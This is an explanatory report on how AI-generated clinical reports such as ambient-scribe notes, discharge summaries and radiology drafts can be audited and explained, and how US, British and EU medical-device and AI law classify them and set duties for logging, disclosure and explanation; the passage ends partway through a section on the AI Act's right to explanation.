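# Auditability and explainability of AI-generated clinical reports: what regulators and clinicians require

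## What AI-generated clinical reports are and what it means to audit or explain them

An AI-generated clinical report is a document about a patient that software drafts and that enters the medical record, usually after a clinician has read, corrected and signed it. Common examples are consultation notes, discharge summaries and radiology reports. Later readers mostly take the report as fact and use it to prescribe and to decide which tests to order or skip. If something goes wrong, a lawyer may read it too. Auditing a report means establishing afterwards how the text was produced and whether it was right. Explaining a report, which overlaps only partly with auditing it, means telling someone, in terms they can use, why the software wrote what it wrote.

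### What goes in and what comes out

An ambient scribe, usually called ambient voice technology in the UK, is a product that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. Its input is audio, sometimes with extra material from the patient's record. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists its outputs as transcripts, summaries arranged by a template, clinical codes, referral letters, letters to patients and suggested actions. The product has to convert speech to text faithfully, then select what belongs in the record. *For the record*, a review of the technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, treats that selection as a judgement about what is clinically relevant and what the note can safely leave out.

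A discharge summary draws on documents that many people have written over days or weeks. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) watched resident doctors in a London hospital group write summaries by hand from admission notes, ward-round entries, specialty reviews, operation notes and test results. The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4 draft two sections, the clinical summary and the plan with its requested actions. A tool that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital demonstrated to NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) has a narrower task. It drafts the narrative, while clinicians write the medication changes, the summary of what they told the patient, and the safety-netting (advice on when to seek help again). The finished letter goes to the patient and their primary care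 provider.

Radiology reports usually have a findings section, which describes the images, and an impression, which draws the conclusion. Some AI systems draft the findings from the images. Others write only the impression, using findings that a radiologist has already dictated. Philips's AutoImpression, which automates the impression, is a case study in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The AI Airlock is the MHRA's programme for working through regulatory problems on real products.

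The shortest reports are also the oldest, and hospitals were using them long before language models existed. An electrocardiograph measures the heart rate and the intervals between waves, and prints a line such as "sinus rhythm, prolonged QT interval". A laboratory system compares a result with the reference range and earlier values, and attaches a comment.

### An invented example

In an invented case, a patient's blood creatinine rises from 92 to 168 µmol/L in two days. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys clear it poorly. The team stops ibuprofen, a painkiller that can harm the kidneys, and the consultant asks aloud for a repeat test within a week. The software's draft reads: "Acute kidney injury, stage 1; ibuprofen stopped".

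All of that is correct. The new value is 1.83 times the old one, and KDIGO, the international standard for grading kidney injury, classifies a rise to 1.5–1.9 times the baseline as stage 1. But the draft omits the repeat test, so a family doctor who receives it would have to think to order one themselves.

### How software composes a sentence

In a rule-based system, people write both the conditions and the wording. To produce the first half of the draft, the program fetches the two creatinine values, divides 168 by 92, compares the result with thresholds that a person has entered, and fills the gap in the template "Acute kidney injury, stage …". The same numbers produce the same sentence every time, and anyone who can read the rule can explain why the sentence appeared. The program mentions a repeat test only if someone has written a rule for one and the request is in a field that the rule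 can reach, which a request spoken on the ward is not.

A generative system has no such rule. It uses a language model, which the hallucination volume of the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes as an algorithm that predicts the next most likely word, or part of a word, from what came before. The developer supplies the transcript, the test results and an instruction. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the note is complete. "Stage 1" appears because those words were probable after that input. The model may have done something equivalent to dividing 168 by 92, but there is no line of code where an inspector could find the division. The same input can also produce a different draft on another run. The basic procedure does not check the text against the consultation,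 so a false statement can read as fluently as a true one.

Some products combine a language model with rules. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a system in which a language model drafts the discharge note, then rules simplify the prescription terms and add standard advice for the patient.

### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is a statement in a generated report that the source data do not support. Source data are whatever the report draws on, including audio, transcripts, measurements, images and earlier records. An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source data that the report leaves out.

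Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes and found many hallucinations and omissions. Two of the products hallucinated physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Another hallucinated note recorded that the clinic had performed an electrocardiogram that day, when the patient still had to arrange one. In one omission, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the advice that followed but omitted the diagnosis. A hallucination can be as small as a single word. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a summary described a patient's narrowed aortic valve as "severe" where the record had "moderate", a difference that could lead a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

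Finding hallucinations and omissions in a generated note takes two searches. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had two doctors review each note. The doctors looked in the transcript for evidence supporting every sentence of the note, and counted a sentence without evidence as a hallucination. They also checked whether every clinically relevant sentence of the transcript was reflected in the note, and counted any that wasn't as an omission. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

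Searching for omissions is harder, partly because people disagree about what is relevant. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that a concise note can legitimately leave things out. The more basic difficulty, they note, is that an omission leaves no text to point to. In the kidney example, a doctor who doubts "stage 1" can look up two numbers, but no phrase in the draft would prompt the doctor to wonder about a repeat test.

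Definitions of hallucination differ in whether they include omissions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses hallucination as an umbrella term that includes neglecting context the user provided, so it covers some omissions. Anyone comparing two products' "hallucination rates" first needs to check what the testers counted as hallucinations.

### Five properties that come apart

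Traceability is the ability to follow a statement in a report back to the source data that support it. In the kidney example, "stage 1" traces back to two laboratory results, and "ibuprofen stopped" to an entry in the medication record. Groundedness is how well the source data support the report as a whole.

The kidney draft is perfectly grounded but still unsafe, because groundedness concerns only the statements a draft contains, not what it omits. Automated checkers can confuse the two. In an MHRA sandbox test cited in Fox and colleagues' census of scribes, an AI judge counted omissions from radiology impressions as failures of groundedness, while radiologists treated them as a separate problem. Groundedness also differs from truth. Suppose the draft had added "patient advised to avoid anti-inflammatory painkillers". That would be sound advice for this patient, but if nobody gave it, the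 record would describe a conversation that never happened. Participants in the MHRA workshop on hallucinations worried about a related case, in which a model draws on its general knowledge to produce statements that are accurate but outside the product's scope. They thought such statements were especially difficult to spot.

Auditability is the property of a system that lets an outsider establish afterwards what the system did and check whether it was right. It depends on an audit trail, the time-stamped record of inputs, software versions, outputs, edits and signatures behind a report. The discharge-summary study shows why inputs belong in that record. Carenzo and colleagues excluded some nursing notes and other entries that the doctors judged less useful. When a patient's notes were too long for the model, they split the text into chunks and had GPT-4 remove repetitions before it wrote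 the summary. These choices were reasonable, but if a fact is missing from the summary, an investigator needs to know whether GPT-4 removed it along with the repetitions, left it out when writing the summary, or never received it because it was in an excluded nursing note.

Traceability can also mean being able to reconstruct a decision by retracing key points in the system's reasoning, as it does in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026). This is much harder than linking a sentence to a blood test, and a product that provides such links may be far from able to reconstruct a decision.

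Explainability is the ability to give a user an understandable account of why the system produced an output. The explainability volume of MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* cites the standard BS/AAMI 34971:2023, under which an explainable system presents the important factors behind a decision in a form humans can understand, where possible with the weight of each. This suits a program that predicts risk from blood pressure and cholesterol, but it works poorly for prose because a list of weights for the words of a transcript would not help a doctor decide whether to sign the report. Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, argue that for generative systems explainability often works better as traceability, which means showing the source, its date, and which words the system retrieved and which it composed. A clinician can then verify "stage 1" in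 seconds, even if the model itself remains entirely opaque.

A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the output. If a clinician asks a generative system why it wrote "AKI stage 1", it might answer that creatinine rose 1.83-fold, which is within the range for stage 1. That answer is medically correct but may not describe how the system produced the label, because the model generates its explanation the same way it generated the note, by predicting likely words. It may have repeated "AKI stage 1" from an earlier note. The same explanation from a rule-based system would be faithful, because that program would have done the calculation. A reader cannot tell from the text alone which explanation is faithful. Tools that analyse a model from outside do not necessarily help. The MHRA reports from its earlier work that explanation methods often fail to show how a model works and add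 another layer of interpretation.

Faithfulness does not guarantee a correct result either. If the rule-based program picks up another patient's creatinine as the baseline, it can accurately report every step that led to the wrong stage.

### Who audits a report, and for what

The signing clinician audits first and has the least time. For the kidney draft, the clinician needs a quick way to trace each statement to its source and a reminder to consider what the draft leaves out. Omeljančiuk and colleagues likewise say that clinicians should know what a generative tool may have omitted or reworded. Participants in the MHRA workshop on explainability warned that too much detail can lower confidence and too little can lead to blind trust. They favoured a short explanation with more detail available on request.

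The next clinician, perhaps a family doctor reading the letter a few days later, was not in the room and probably has no access to the recording, so their ability to check the letter depends on what is sent with it. The patient may be better placed to check it, since they may have heard the consultant ask for the test. A patient who can read the draft can compare it with their memory, though only for things they heard and understood. Workshop participants thought that most patients have little interest in technical detail and want a readable account of how others reached decisions about their health.

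A hospital looks for patterns of error. Forty missing repeat tests in a month, all since the last software update, would point to a fault in the product rather than an isolated slip. NHS England tells organisations that adopt AI scribes to audit their clinical documentation continually, and to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

The regulator has to judge how the product performs across all its users, including after release. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives two reasons for monitoring products in use: controlled testing does not sufficiently reproduce real conditions, and clinicians may scrutinise drafts less as they come to trust them. Human review can therefore become a weaker safeguard even if the software does not change.

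A court may be the last to examine the report, perhaps years later. Suppose nobody repeats the invented patient's blood test and the patient's kidneys fail. The court would want to know whether the consultant asked for the test, whether the draft contained the request, whether anyone edited it out, and who signed the note. NHS England warns that health service organisations may still be liable for claims arising from AI products. Its list of questions for suppliers includes how long the product keeps the audio, the transcript, the user's interactions and the final output. In this case the request was only spoken. If the hospital has deleted the recording and the transcript, the signed note will show a correct diagnosis and a sensible change of medication, and the only evidence of the request will be what people remember.

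## Deciding whether report software is a medical device

Before a hospital asks how a product links statements to sources or what it logs, someone has to determine whether the law treats it as a medical device. This largely determines whether anyone outside the hospital examines the product before clinicians use it. If it is a device and carries more than the lowest risk, the manufacturer usually needs the agreement of a regulator or an independent certifier before selling it. If it is not a device, the hospital and the signing clinician have to find its faults themselves.

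Regulators start from a product's intended purpose, which is the use its manufacturer states. They also assess each function separately, so if a scribe transcribes consultations and suggests diagnoses, the transcription may fall outside device law and the suggestions inside it. Software that counts as a device may still not be examined by an outside body. In Great Britain and the European Union, manufacturers of most devices in the lowest class declare their own compliance, and the US regulator has said it will not enforce the rules for some software that is legally a device.

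### The four criteria in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a webinar for manufacturers, lists these exclusions, which include software for the administrative support of a health care facility, electronic patient records, and software that transfers, stores or displays data or converts its format. A product that only turns speech into text probably falls within these exclusions.

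Software that helps a clinician decide something needs a different exclusion, the one for clinical decision support. It has four criteria, and the manufacturer must intend the software to meet all of them:

1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
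3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current interpretation of these criteria. The FDA issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a September 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

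The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. Software that detects an irregular rhythm in the heart's electrical trace, such as the software behind the automatic reading on an electrocardiogram, analyses a pattern, so it fails criterion 1 and is a device. But if a cardiologist writes "atrial fibrillation" on the same tracing, the FDA counts those words as medical information, and other software can use them without failing criterion 1. Similarly, one blood glucose result is information, while the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, which matters for the kidney example.

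Criterion 3 concerns the software's output. A list of possible diagnoses or treatments meets it, even if the software ranks them, but a single specific diagnosis or instruction does not, because the FDA sees that as directing the clinician's judgement. Under the January guidance, the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, meaning it does not plan to enforce the device requirements. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not changed its interpretation of the statute. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse its policy without any new law. Covington also notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should decide that a single recommendation is "clinically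 appropriate".

Under Criterion 4, whether software is legally a device depends partly on its explainability. One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammography report, and lists follow-up options. The FDA treats it as a device even though it analyses no images, gives several options and has no urgent use, all of which favour exclusion. Clinicians cannot tell which information the software considered or which variables influenced the list, and they have too little detail about the training data to judge whether the results apply to other patients. Software that produced the same list could fall outside device law if its developer gave clinicians the information they needed to check it.

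Software can also fail criterion 4 when a decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Suppose software uses a radiologist's written score from a suspected stroke patient's head scan to decide whether to start a particular drug. The FDA classes it as a device, even though it does not analyze the image, because the decision is time-critical and the output is a specific treatment instruction.

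### A radiologist's findings and a radiologist's images

The guidance has no example of an ambient scribe. Its closest match to the software in this field is an example from radiology, illustrated here with an invented patient. A radiologist looks at a chest scan and dictates that there is a solid 7 mm nodule in the right lung. Software turns the dictated findings into a proposed summary and adds a recommendation for another scan in 6 to 12 months, the interval that a widely used guideline gives for an incidental nodule of that size. The radiologist then reviews, revises and finalises the text.

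The software reads only text, so it meets criterion 1, and a radiologist's findings are medical information, so it meets criterion 2. It fails criterion 3 because it makes one specific recommendation. Under the new policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the radiologist can check the basis of the recommendation, as criterion 4 requires. According to one specialist in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, the FDA would have regulated such a function under the previous version because it produces a specific diagnostic recommendation, even though it reads only text.

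If the software measures the nodule itself, it has analysed a medical image, even though the finished sentence might be identical, down to the "7 mm". Faruq and Deoras mark this variant as failing criterion 1, and it stays under FDA oversight. They mark another variant as failing criterion 2 because, although it reads only text, it bases its recommendation on information that nobody can verify as coming from well-understood and accepted sources.

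A practical reason for drawing the line at the image is that a radiologist who dictated "7 mm" can check the summary against their own words in a few seconds. If the software supplied the measurement, the radiologist has to go back to the scan and measure again. Text-only software can still do harm, for instance by dropping a second nodule from the summary, and under the January policy the radiologist may be the only person who looks for such errors. Philips's AutoImpression also works from dictated findings, but its status would depend on its stated purpose and its other functions.

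### Designations and clearances for software that reads the image

A company needs FDA authorisation to sell software that drafts a report directly from an X-ray. Several companies are working towards it, and in 2026 the agency gave some of them a breakthrough designation. This designation brings more regular contact with the agency, flexible trial design where appropriate, and priority in the queue for review (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). It is not an approval, and the company still has to show that the product works.

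*Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reported the first of these on 5 March. It went to Cognita Chest X-Ray (Cognita CXR), a vision-language model, which takes in images and produces text. Preliminary data suggested an 18 percent gain in the efficiency of reading chest X-rays. On 25 June, Aidoc announced a designation for its tool First Read. *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a feature that would generate preliminary reports covering more than 100 findings. The designation is much narrower. Palmer reports that it covers the tool's detection and description of four life-threatening findings.

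The FDA had authorised neither product at that point. Radiology practices were already using them, but only in research approved by an institutional review board, the committee that oversees studies on people. In late November Harrison.ai, another radiology company, announced a breakthrough device designation for its own draft-reporting software. Its press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the software as "for investigational use only". The company adds that only 16 percent of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

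Draft reports are hard to test partly because they can contain so much. A conventional radiology tool looks for one or a few findings, and its developer can test each of them. A free-text draft may mention any of thousands of findings, each with a location, a severity and a comparison with earlier images. Cognita's chief executive told Palmer that testing every one would be infeasible. The FDA and the companies therefore have to agree on what testing is sufficient, and the designation gives them a channel to do so.

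The FDA has, however, cleared software that generates reports from images. On 28 July 2026 it sent a clearance letter (K260303) for the See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (FDA, 2026). Healthcare Dive reports that DeepHealth, the company behind the tool, belongs to the imaging chain RadNet, which plans to offer it across its centres by the end of the year. The software analyses breast ultrasound images and marks a suspicious lesion in two views. It then describes the lesion's shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and posterior features, and assigns a category from BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary for breast imaging. It generates a report from these results, and a physician can edit any part of the report before approving it.

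This was a 510(k) clearance (premarket notification), in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The comparison device was a breast ultrasound analyser that the FDA cleared in December 2021. See-Mode's earlier thyroid tool, which the FDA's published summary cites as a reference, also generates a report from images, so the breast tool was not the first of its kind.

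These products differ from Cognita CXR and First Read in the range of things they can write. The breast tool fills in five descriptors and one category, and a tester can check each against expert judgement. Its clearance is weak evidence of how the FDA would assess a model that composes free text about anything visible on a chest X-ray. A September clearance for another DeepHealth product doesn't settle that question either. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), that product is built on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use, but the FDA cleared it to detect and locate suspected abnormalities. As of early December 2026, the FDA appears not to have cleared any generative system that drafts a free-text report from an X-ray.

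Harrison.ai had also petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from premarket notification under certain conditions. One of the four types includes the breast ultrasound tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that the American process is burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI, and that manufacturers therefore often bring only a limited part of their product to the US market. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would have assessed its device's risks and drawn up a plan for monitoring it after release.

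The FDA refused the 510(k) exemption on 1 April 2026. One reason, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that an earlier clearance does not prove that a manufacturer will develop its next device properly. For one category of software, the FDA had put every successful application over several years on hold at some stage, each time partly because of deficiencies in performance testing or results. Many of the applicants already held an authorisation for a similar product.

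The petition also claimed that radiologists would readily notice a change that made a device less safe. The FDA rejected this because the true diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist reads the image. On a screening mammogram, for example, a physician may be unable to tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The agency suggested that companies instead use predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA agrees in advance to specified future changes. The 510(k) requirement has not closed the market, since Carey counts at least 255 radiology AI devices that went through that route in 2025.

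This reasoning is slightly at odds with the January guidance, in which the FDA relies on a clinician's review to keep text-only tools safe. The two positions are compatible if clinicians can check text against text much more reliably than they can check a machine's reading of an image. That is plausible for a short impression, but less obvious for a summary of a long hospital stay, where the clinician may not have read all the source data.

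### Where Great Britain draws the line

The MHRA's guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, explains which products count as medical devices in Britain. It gives five examples of products that do not and four of products that do.

The products that are not medical devices transcribe a consultation, summarise it, arrange its content into structured fields such as a medication list, suggest clinical codes for conditions that someone named aloud, or draft a discharge summary or letter from existing information. In every case a clinician reviews the result, and the product adds no new information to influence a clinical decision. For example, a product may suggest the code for asthma if the doctor said "asthma", but not if it has to deduce asthma from a description of wheezing at night.

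Three of the devices go further. One offers "generated insights" with possible diagnoses and treatments. Another combines dictation with test results and suggests diagnoses for the report. A third saves transcripts to the patient's record without review, decides which tests the patient needs and orders them. The fourth only summarises consultations, like one of the non-devices, but it is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

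That last example follows from British law, which defines intended purpose through the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. A manufacturer cannot avoid medical device status simply by adding a disclaimer. If a sales presentation promotes a feature that suggests diagnoses, the MHRA will not accept small print saying the product is not for diagnosis. The MHRA also expects manufacturers to consider what a reasonable user would think the product does, given its design and presentation.

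Under the British rules, only some software devices need outside assessment. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in class IIa or higher, and an approved body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must assess it. Direct diagnosis includes giving the diagnosis itself or supplying decisive information for it. One MHRA example is a product that estimates the probability of a disease from a consultation, when clinicians are meant to rely on that estimate to choose treatment. Most other software devices are in class I, and their manufacturers certify them themselves.

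The guidance changed what the NHS asks of suppliers, although its registry of self-certified scribe suppliers continues. Suppliers previously had to register their products with the MHRA as class I devices to join the registry, according to the Royal College of Physicians, the professional body for hospital physicians. In its letter to hospitals on the day of the guidance, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England confirmed with the MHRA that some products that only transcribe, summarise, draft correspondence or suggest codes for review are not medical devices.

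The Royal College of Physicians objects that similar technologies may now face different rules depending on how companies market them, regardless of what the software does in practice. It calls AI scribes "inference machines" because a scribe that summarises has to judge what is important enough to include. The college argues that if such a summary informs a diagnosis or treatment, the software is in effect providing decision support. It also expects that individual clinicians and hospitals will bear more of the responsibility for errors.

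The MHRA's own examples support the college's point about marketing, because the agency treats only one of two products with identical functions as a medical device. The agency can reply that the law defines a device by its purpose, and that a manufacturer who promises better diagnosis should have to prove it. The point about selection is harder to answer. In the kidney example, the draft that left out the repeat blood test recommended nothing and added nothing, so it would count as administrative, even though the omission could lead to the patient losing their kidneys.

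The practical loss is smaller than the college's statement might suggest, though, because class I registration never required an independent body to test a scribe. Without it, manufacturers of these products avoid the legal duties that apply even to class I devices, such as reporting serious incidents to the MHRA. NHS England expects hospitals to use contracts to replace some of these protections. Its letter asks boards to secure rights to audit compliance and to manage changes in functionality, including when the supplier updates the AI model.

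### When a product outgrows its purpose

Those contract terms matter because a scribe's functions can change quickly. A general-purpose language model that summarises a consultation can usually also suggest a diagnosis if asked. The manufacturer may need only a new instruction to the model and a new button to turn a scribe into a diagnostic tool. The MHRA therefore tells manufacturers to reconsider device status with every change to a product, and NHS England asks hospitals to have a process for reviewing changes that may alter that status.

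A product can also go beyond its stated purpose without any decision by the manufacturer. A doctor might type "and list the likely causes" into a scribe's box for formatting preferences, and the scribe might then list them. The model might also add a probable cause from its training without being asked, as participants in the MHRA's workshop on hallucinations feared. The MHRA says that neither user misuse nor an unintended output in itself creates a new intended purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and it regards warnings to users as the weakest way to reduce a risk.

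If one note in fifty contains a diagnosis that nobody in the room mentioned, the product may still formally be a non-device, but clinicians are receiving diagnostic suggestions that no one has evaluated. To find out whether this is happening, the hospital has to compare notes with transcripts over time, which is possible only if it keeps both.

### Classification in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from intended purpose, as shown by the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, monitoring, prediction or treatment. General-purpose software does not become a device merely because a hospital uses it. The EU's guidance on medical software, MDCG 2019-11, also excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for data. Software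 that generates summaries does more than that, so its status depends on whether the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose or only for documentation.

Rule 11 of the regulation then assigns a class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb. All other software is in class I.

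The EU rule covers more products than the British rule, which comes from an older EU directive and depends on whether a product allows direct diagnosis. A product that suggests follow-up appointments without proposing a diagnosis might be in class I in Great Britain, where the manufacturer certifies itself. In the EU, those suggestions count as information for a therapeutic decision, so the product is in at least class IIa. From class IIa upwards, a notified body, the EU's equivalent of an approved body, has to assess the manufacturer's evidence. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so a company that sells throughout the United Kingdom has to comply with both sets of rules.

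The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. The Medical Device Regulation is on the list, and it requires a notified body to assess generative systems in class IIa or above. These systems are therefore also high-risk under the Act, which adds duties such as logging and human oversight. A generative system in class I is not high-risk by this route.

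The AI Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, because such software does not infer anything in the Act's sense. A program that divides one creatinine value by another and looks up the stage could therefore be a class IIa device without being a high-risk AI system, while a language model that proposes the same stage would be both. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Rule 11 and to the link between the two laws, so a manufacturer planning a launch also has to track that proposal.

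### Four functions under three regimes

The kidney example is the hardest of the four functions to classify, because "acute kidney injury, stage 1" can reach the draft in two ways. The software has documented a diagnosis if it wrote down what the consultant said aloud, but it has made one if nobody said it and the software worked it out from two creatinine results. The finished notes would look the same, so only a record of the inputs could show which had happened. The table below covers software that works out the diagnosis itself.

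In the United States, the first difficulty is whether two creatinine results make a pattern. The FDA describes a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements. It treats software as a device if it estimates the size of a heart attack from serial readings, over 24 hours, of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. But software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel and recommends several options for intravenous fluids is not a device in the FDA's view. That panel includes creatinine, and two values taken two days apart look more like the daily panel than like the troponin series. However, the kidney diagnosis depends on the change between the two values, so a manufacturer could not be certain whether the FDA would treat its software as a device.

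The software's single answer is the next difficulty. The FDA's enforcement discretion covers a single diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values if the alternatives are highly improbable. A 1.83-fold rise in creatinine within two days meets the KDIGO definition of acute kidney injury, so another label is unlikely, although the injury may have several possible causes. A line in a draft letter would probably qualify, provided that the clinician can see both creatinine values and the threshold. An alarm for the ward to act at once would not qualify, because of its urgency.

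The answer is clearer under British and EU law. The MHRA describes a similar product, which combines dictation with test results and suggests diagnoses, and treats it as a medical device. The agency notes that such a product may show little or none of its reasoning. Displaying the calculation would remove that concern, but the product would still have a diagnostic purpose. In the EU, Rule 11 puts it in class IIa or higher.

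Each entry assumes that a clinician reviews the output and that the manufacturer's marketing matches the function described.

| Function | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe a consultation | Probably not a device, since it converts speech to text and recommends nothing | Not a device | Not a device if the stated purpose is only documentation |
| Summarise a consultation | Probably not a device if it only documents; any recommendations must meet the four criteria | Not a device if it adds nothing new and the manufacturer makes no medical claims | Depends on the stated purpose; class IIa or higher, and high-risk under the AI Act, if the summary is meant to inform diagnosis or treatment |
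| Propose "acute kidney injury, stage 1" from two creatinine results | Uncertain; probably under enforcement discretion if the use is not urgent and the clinician can check the basis | Device; class IIa if it supplies the diagnosis or decisive information for it, with certification by an approved body | Device in class IIa or higher, with assessment by a notified body; high-risk if the software is an AI system |
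| Draft a report from an X-ray | Device that needs FDA authorisation; apparently none yet for generative free-text drafting | Device, in class IIa or higher if it allows direct diagnosis, with certification by an approved body | Device in class IIa or higher, with assessment by a notified body; high-risk under the AI Act |

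## What the law requires to be logged, disclosed and explained

A product's classification determines many of its legal duties, but not all. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom each spread their rules on records and explanations across several laws written for different purposes, and some of those rules also apply to AI scribes that are not medical devices. Lawyers and vendors often say that regulators want traceability, documentation and reasons that a person can review, and seldom want an account of the model's internal workings. The laws mostly support this, but "traceability" in a statute tends to mean only a record that the system ran, rather than a link from each sentence in a report to its source.

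### Who owes what under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. For report software, the provider is normally the manufacturer and the deployer is the hospital. A doctor who runs a private practice is also a deployer, but one employed by a hospital is not. The hospital may still assign an employed doctor to oversee the system.

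The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, a category that includes generative report software in class IIa or above.

| Article | Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime | Manufacturer |
| 13 | Give users the information they need to interpret the output, including accuracy, known risks and how to read the logs | Manufacturer |
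| 14 | Design the system so that a person can oversee, override and stop it | Manufacturer |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Manufacturer |
| 26 | Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, report incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Hospital |
| 86 | Explain the system's role in certain decisions to the person affected | Deployer, but rarely for a medical device |

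Article 12 sets out the purposes of the logs but leaves their content largely open. The logs must record events that help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and that help the manufacturer and the hospital monitor it in use. The Act gives a minimum list of entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, so there is no such list for clinical reports. Logs for biometric identification must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

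A manufacturer could therefore log that a certain user generated a discharge summary at 10:42 with version 3.1 of the model, without storing the draft or the transcript. Whether that is enough to comply depends on how an authority interprets "events relevant for" identifying risks. In the invented kidney case, such a log would show that the software produced a draft that morning, but not whether the draft mentioned the repeat blood test.

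The six-month minimum is also short for medicine, where a dispute may begin years after the consultation. Other EU or national law can lengthen the period, but data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. National rules on medical records may not solve the problem. Germany's Civil Code, for example, requires doctors to keep patient files for ten years after treatment ends and to leave the original wording visible when they correct an entry. This protects the signed note, but it is less clear whether it protects a draft that a clinician changed before signing.

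If an AI scribe runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer probably holds most of the logs, and the hospital has to keep only the logs it controls. A hospital that wants to investigate an error therefore needs a contract that gives it access to the manufacturer's logs.

Article 13 is the closest the Act comes to a general duty of explanation. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the circumstances in which it may create risks. Where appropriate, they must also report how well it performs for particular groups of patients. They must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A manufacturer can meet much of this with a good manual, and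 the Act doesn't require the screen to show a reason beside every statement.

Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without sufficient checking), and disregard or reverse what it produces. A clinician can easily override a draft report by deleting a sentence, but noticing an error is harder, and when the draft omits something, there is no text to override. The German Medical Association argues in a position paper (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) that doctors are responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment and cannot delegate its supervision, even to an AI. On that view, a hospital that buys an AI scribe must also give its doctors time to supervise it, and Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support.

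### Whether a patient can demand an explanation

Article 86 appears to help patients who want to know how software shaped a medical report. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

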